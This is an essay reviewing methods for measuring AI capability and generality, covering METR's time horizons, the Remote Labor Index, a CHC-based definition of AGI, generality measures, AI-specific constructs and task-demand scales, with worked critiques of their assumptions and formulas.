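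METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. The tasks are mostly software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with answers that can be checked. The horizon is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do a five-minute task of another kind, such as calming an angry customer. If a job required five tasks at the model's horizon and failures were independent, the model would finish it only about 3% of the time.

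The Remote Labor Index comes closest to sampling ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), when the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for two other leading models. This is strong evidence of growing breadth, and it partly answers the complaint that benchmark scores don't carry over to real work. But the model falls short on more than half the projects, and the percentage doesn't identify which ones. The index also leaves out work that can't be done remotely or handed over as a finished project.

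### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Measuring breadth directly requires choosing which tasks to include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes its list from the CHC model of human abilities and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

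Hendrycks and colleagues mostly avoid relying on the disputed premise that human factors apply to AI. They test each ability separately, so a high mathematics score never counts as evidence of good vision. They use the CHC model as a checklist, which can be useful whether or not the items on it correlate in AI systems.

The premise is still needed within each ability, because no battery can include every visual task, for example, and a few have to stand for the rest. In people, the correlations between visual tasks justify this, but a model might recognise objects well and still be unable to follow a line through a tangle. Researchers need data from AI models to know whether one task can stand for another.

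Like the human tests it is based on, the checklist includes few abilities that nearly everyone has, so an AI system could in principle score 100% and still lack an ability that every healthy adult has. Some items may also be weaker evidence of intelligence in machines than in people. Speed is a sign of ability in people, but *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that smaller AI models are usually faster than larger ones without being more intelligent.

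Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, even though it would forget everything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total.

### Should we talk about generality instead?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking whether models are intelligent. They argue that tests of intelligence assume a real capacity behind the scores and a fixed set of tasks that reveals it, and that neither assumption has much support. They also show that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks aren't always the ones people prefer to use. They propose to measure generality, which they first define as

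E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is how well model M does on task t, and Q describes which tasks occur and how often. To those who think intelligence is real, they reply that overlapping tasks can explain why a system does well on many of them, so there is no need for a further capacity. This is close to Thomson's explanation of g.

The proposal lets people agree on how many tasks a system does well even if they disagree about what intelligence is. But the result depends on Q. Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics and 30% on pictures, while another scores 60% and 65%. If the two subjects count equally, the second model leads 62.5% to 60%. If mathematics counts double, the first leads 70% to 62%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this problem has no general solution, because there are endless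 possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but deny that one number can measure it.

That objection rules out a universal score, but not a score for a stated purpose. A hospital, for example, can list the tasks it needs done and how often each comes up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that if AI has a different pattern of strengths from people, it will sometimes fail at things people find obvious. They argue that such failures don't on their own show that it lacks general intelligence, and that excellent IQ scores don't show that it has it, which both sides of the AGI debate tend to miss.

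In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar and colleagues adopt the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which is one divided by the spread, but their formula for the spread departs from the original and needs correcting. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty D and nothing harder, it gives a squared spread of D³/12 instead of zero. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 therefore gets a lower generality (0.43) than one that stops at difficulty 2 (1.22), although each solves every task up to its limit.

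They also claim that the error of an estimate shrinks with the total number of questions, whether these come from many tasks or few. But their derivation contains another error term, which depends only on the number of tasks, and they drop it at the end. Because of this term, estimating breadth takes many different tasks. If a model's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over ten tasks will typically be off by about 9 points, even with a million questions on each.

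### Constructs made for AI

Another objection to relying on generality alone is that it doesn't help researchers predict performance on tasks outside Q. Wang and colleagues think such prediction is the main reason to look for constructs, the unobserved attributes that psychologists use to explain performance on many tasks. For example, nobody can test a medical assistant on every case it will meet, but researchers might be able to predict how it would handle new cases if they could measure its clinical reasoning and communication.

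Wang and colleagues propose finding constructs in AI systems instead of assuming human ones. Researchers would begin with suggestions from experts or a factor analysis of AI scores, then write test items that depend on the construct and on little else. Finally, they would check that the test gives consistent results and predicts something that matters, such as patient satisfaction. Some constructs would need a new definition. Emotional intelligence in people includes awareness of one's own emotions, but for an AI system Wang and colleagues would keep only recognising, understanding and responding to other people's emotions. Other constructs, such as a tendency to make up facts, might hardly apply to healthy people.

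Later research has done the early steps better than the last one, validation. The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in 591 language models is a construct from AI data, and so is the "Pinocchio dimension", which partly reflects how readily models claim to have experiences. Kearns came closest to validation by predicting models' scores on tasks he had left out of the analysis, but those tasks came from the same benchmark as the rest. Predicting such scores is much easier than predicting how an AI medical assistant will treat patients. Wang and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that good construct scores would allow confident predictions even about medical practices that don't exist yet.

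AI constructs may also go out of date. A factor describes differences within a particular population of models, and a new training method could produce models that differ in other ways. Psychologists rarely face this problem, because people change much more slowly.

### Measuring what tasks demand

Another approach starts with the tasks instead of factors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as kinds of knowledge, reasoning and attention. A language model uses written criteria to rate each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers gave 15 language models about 16,000 rated questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

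Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 for logical reasoning and 2.5 for chemistry. It should be able to answer a question that demands level 4 reasoning and level 1 chemistry, but probably not one that demands level 1 reasoning and level 4 chemistry. Most people might find the two questions equally hard, and an overall score couldn't distinguish between them.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. It was right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed, because always predicting success would be 75% accurate for a model that gets 75% of questions right. The program also did better than programs that used the text of the questions directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen before. The advantage on unseen benchmarks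 is the more important result, because a list of past scores is least useful there.

This method doesn't assume that AI abilities correlate the way human abilities do. The scales describe the questions, and each model's profile comes from its own answers. METR's time horizon is similar but uses a single scale, how long a task takes a person. The method's eighteen scales can explain why a model fails at a task that takes a person five minutes.

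But the scales can only capture demands that somebody thought to include. If a task is hard for AI because it requires something people do without noticing, such as realising that a client has changed their mind, its ratings will be too low and the method will overestimate the AI's chance of success. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on benchmark questions, which are short and have agreed answers. Researchers could rate the projects in the Remote Labor Index the same way and test whether the ratings predict which projects a model will fail.
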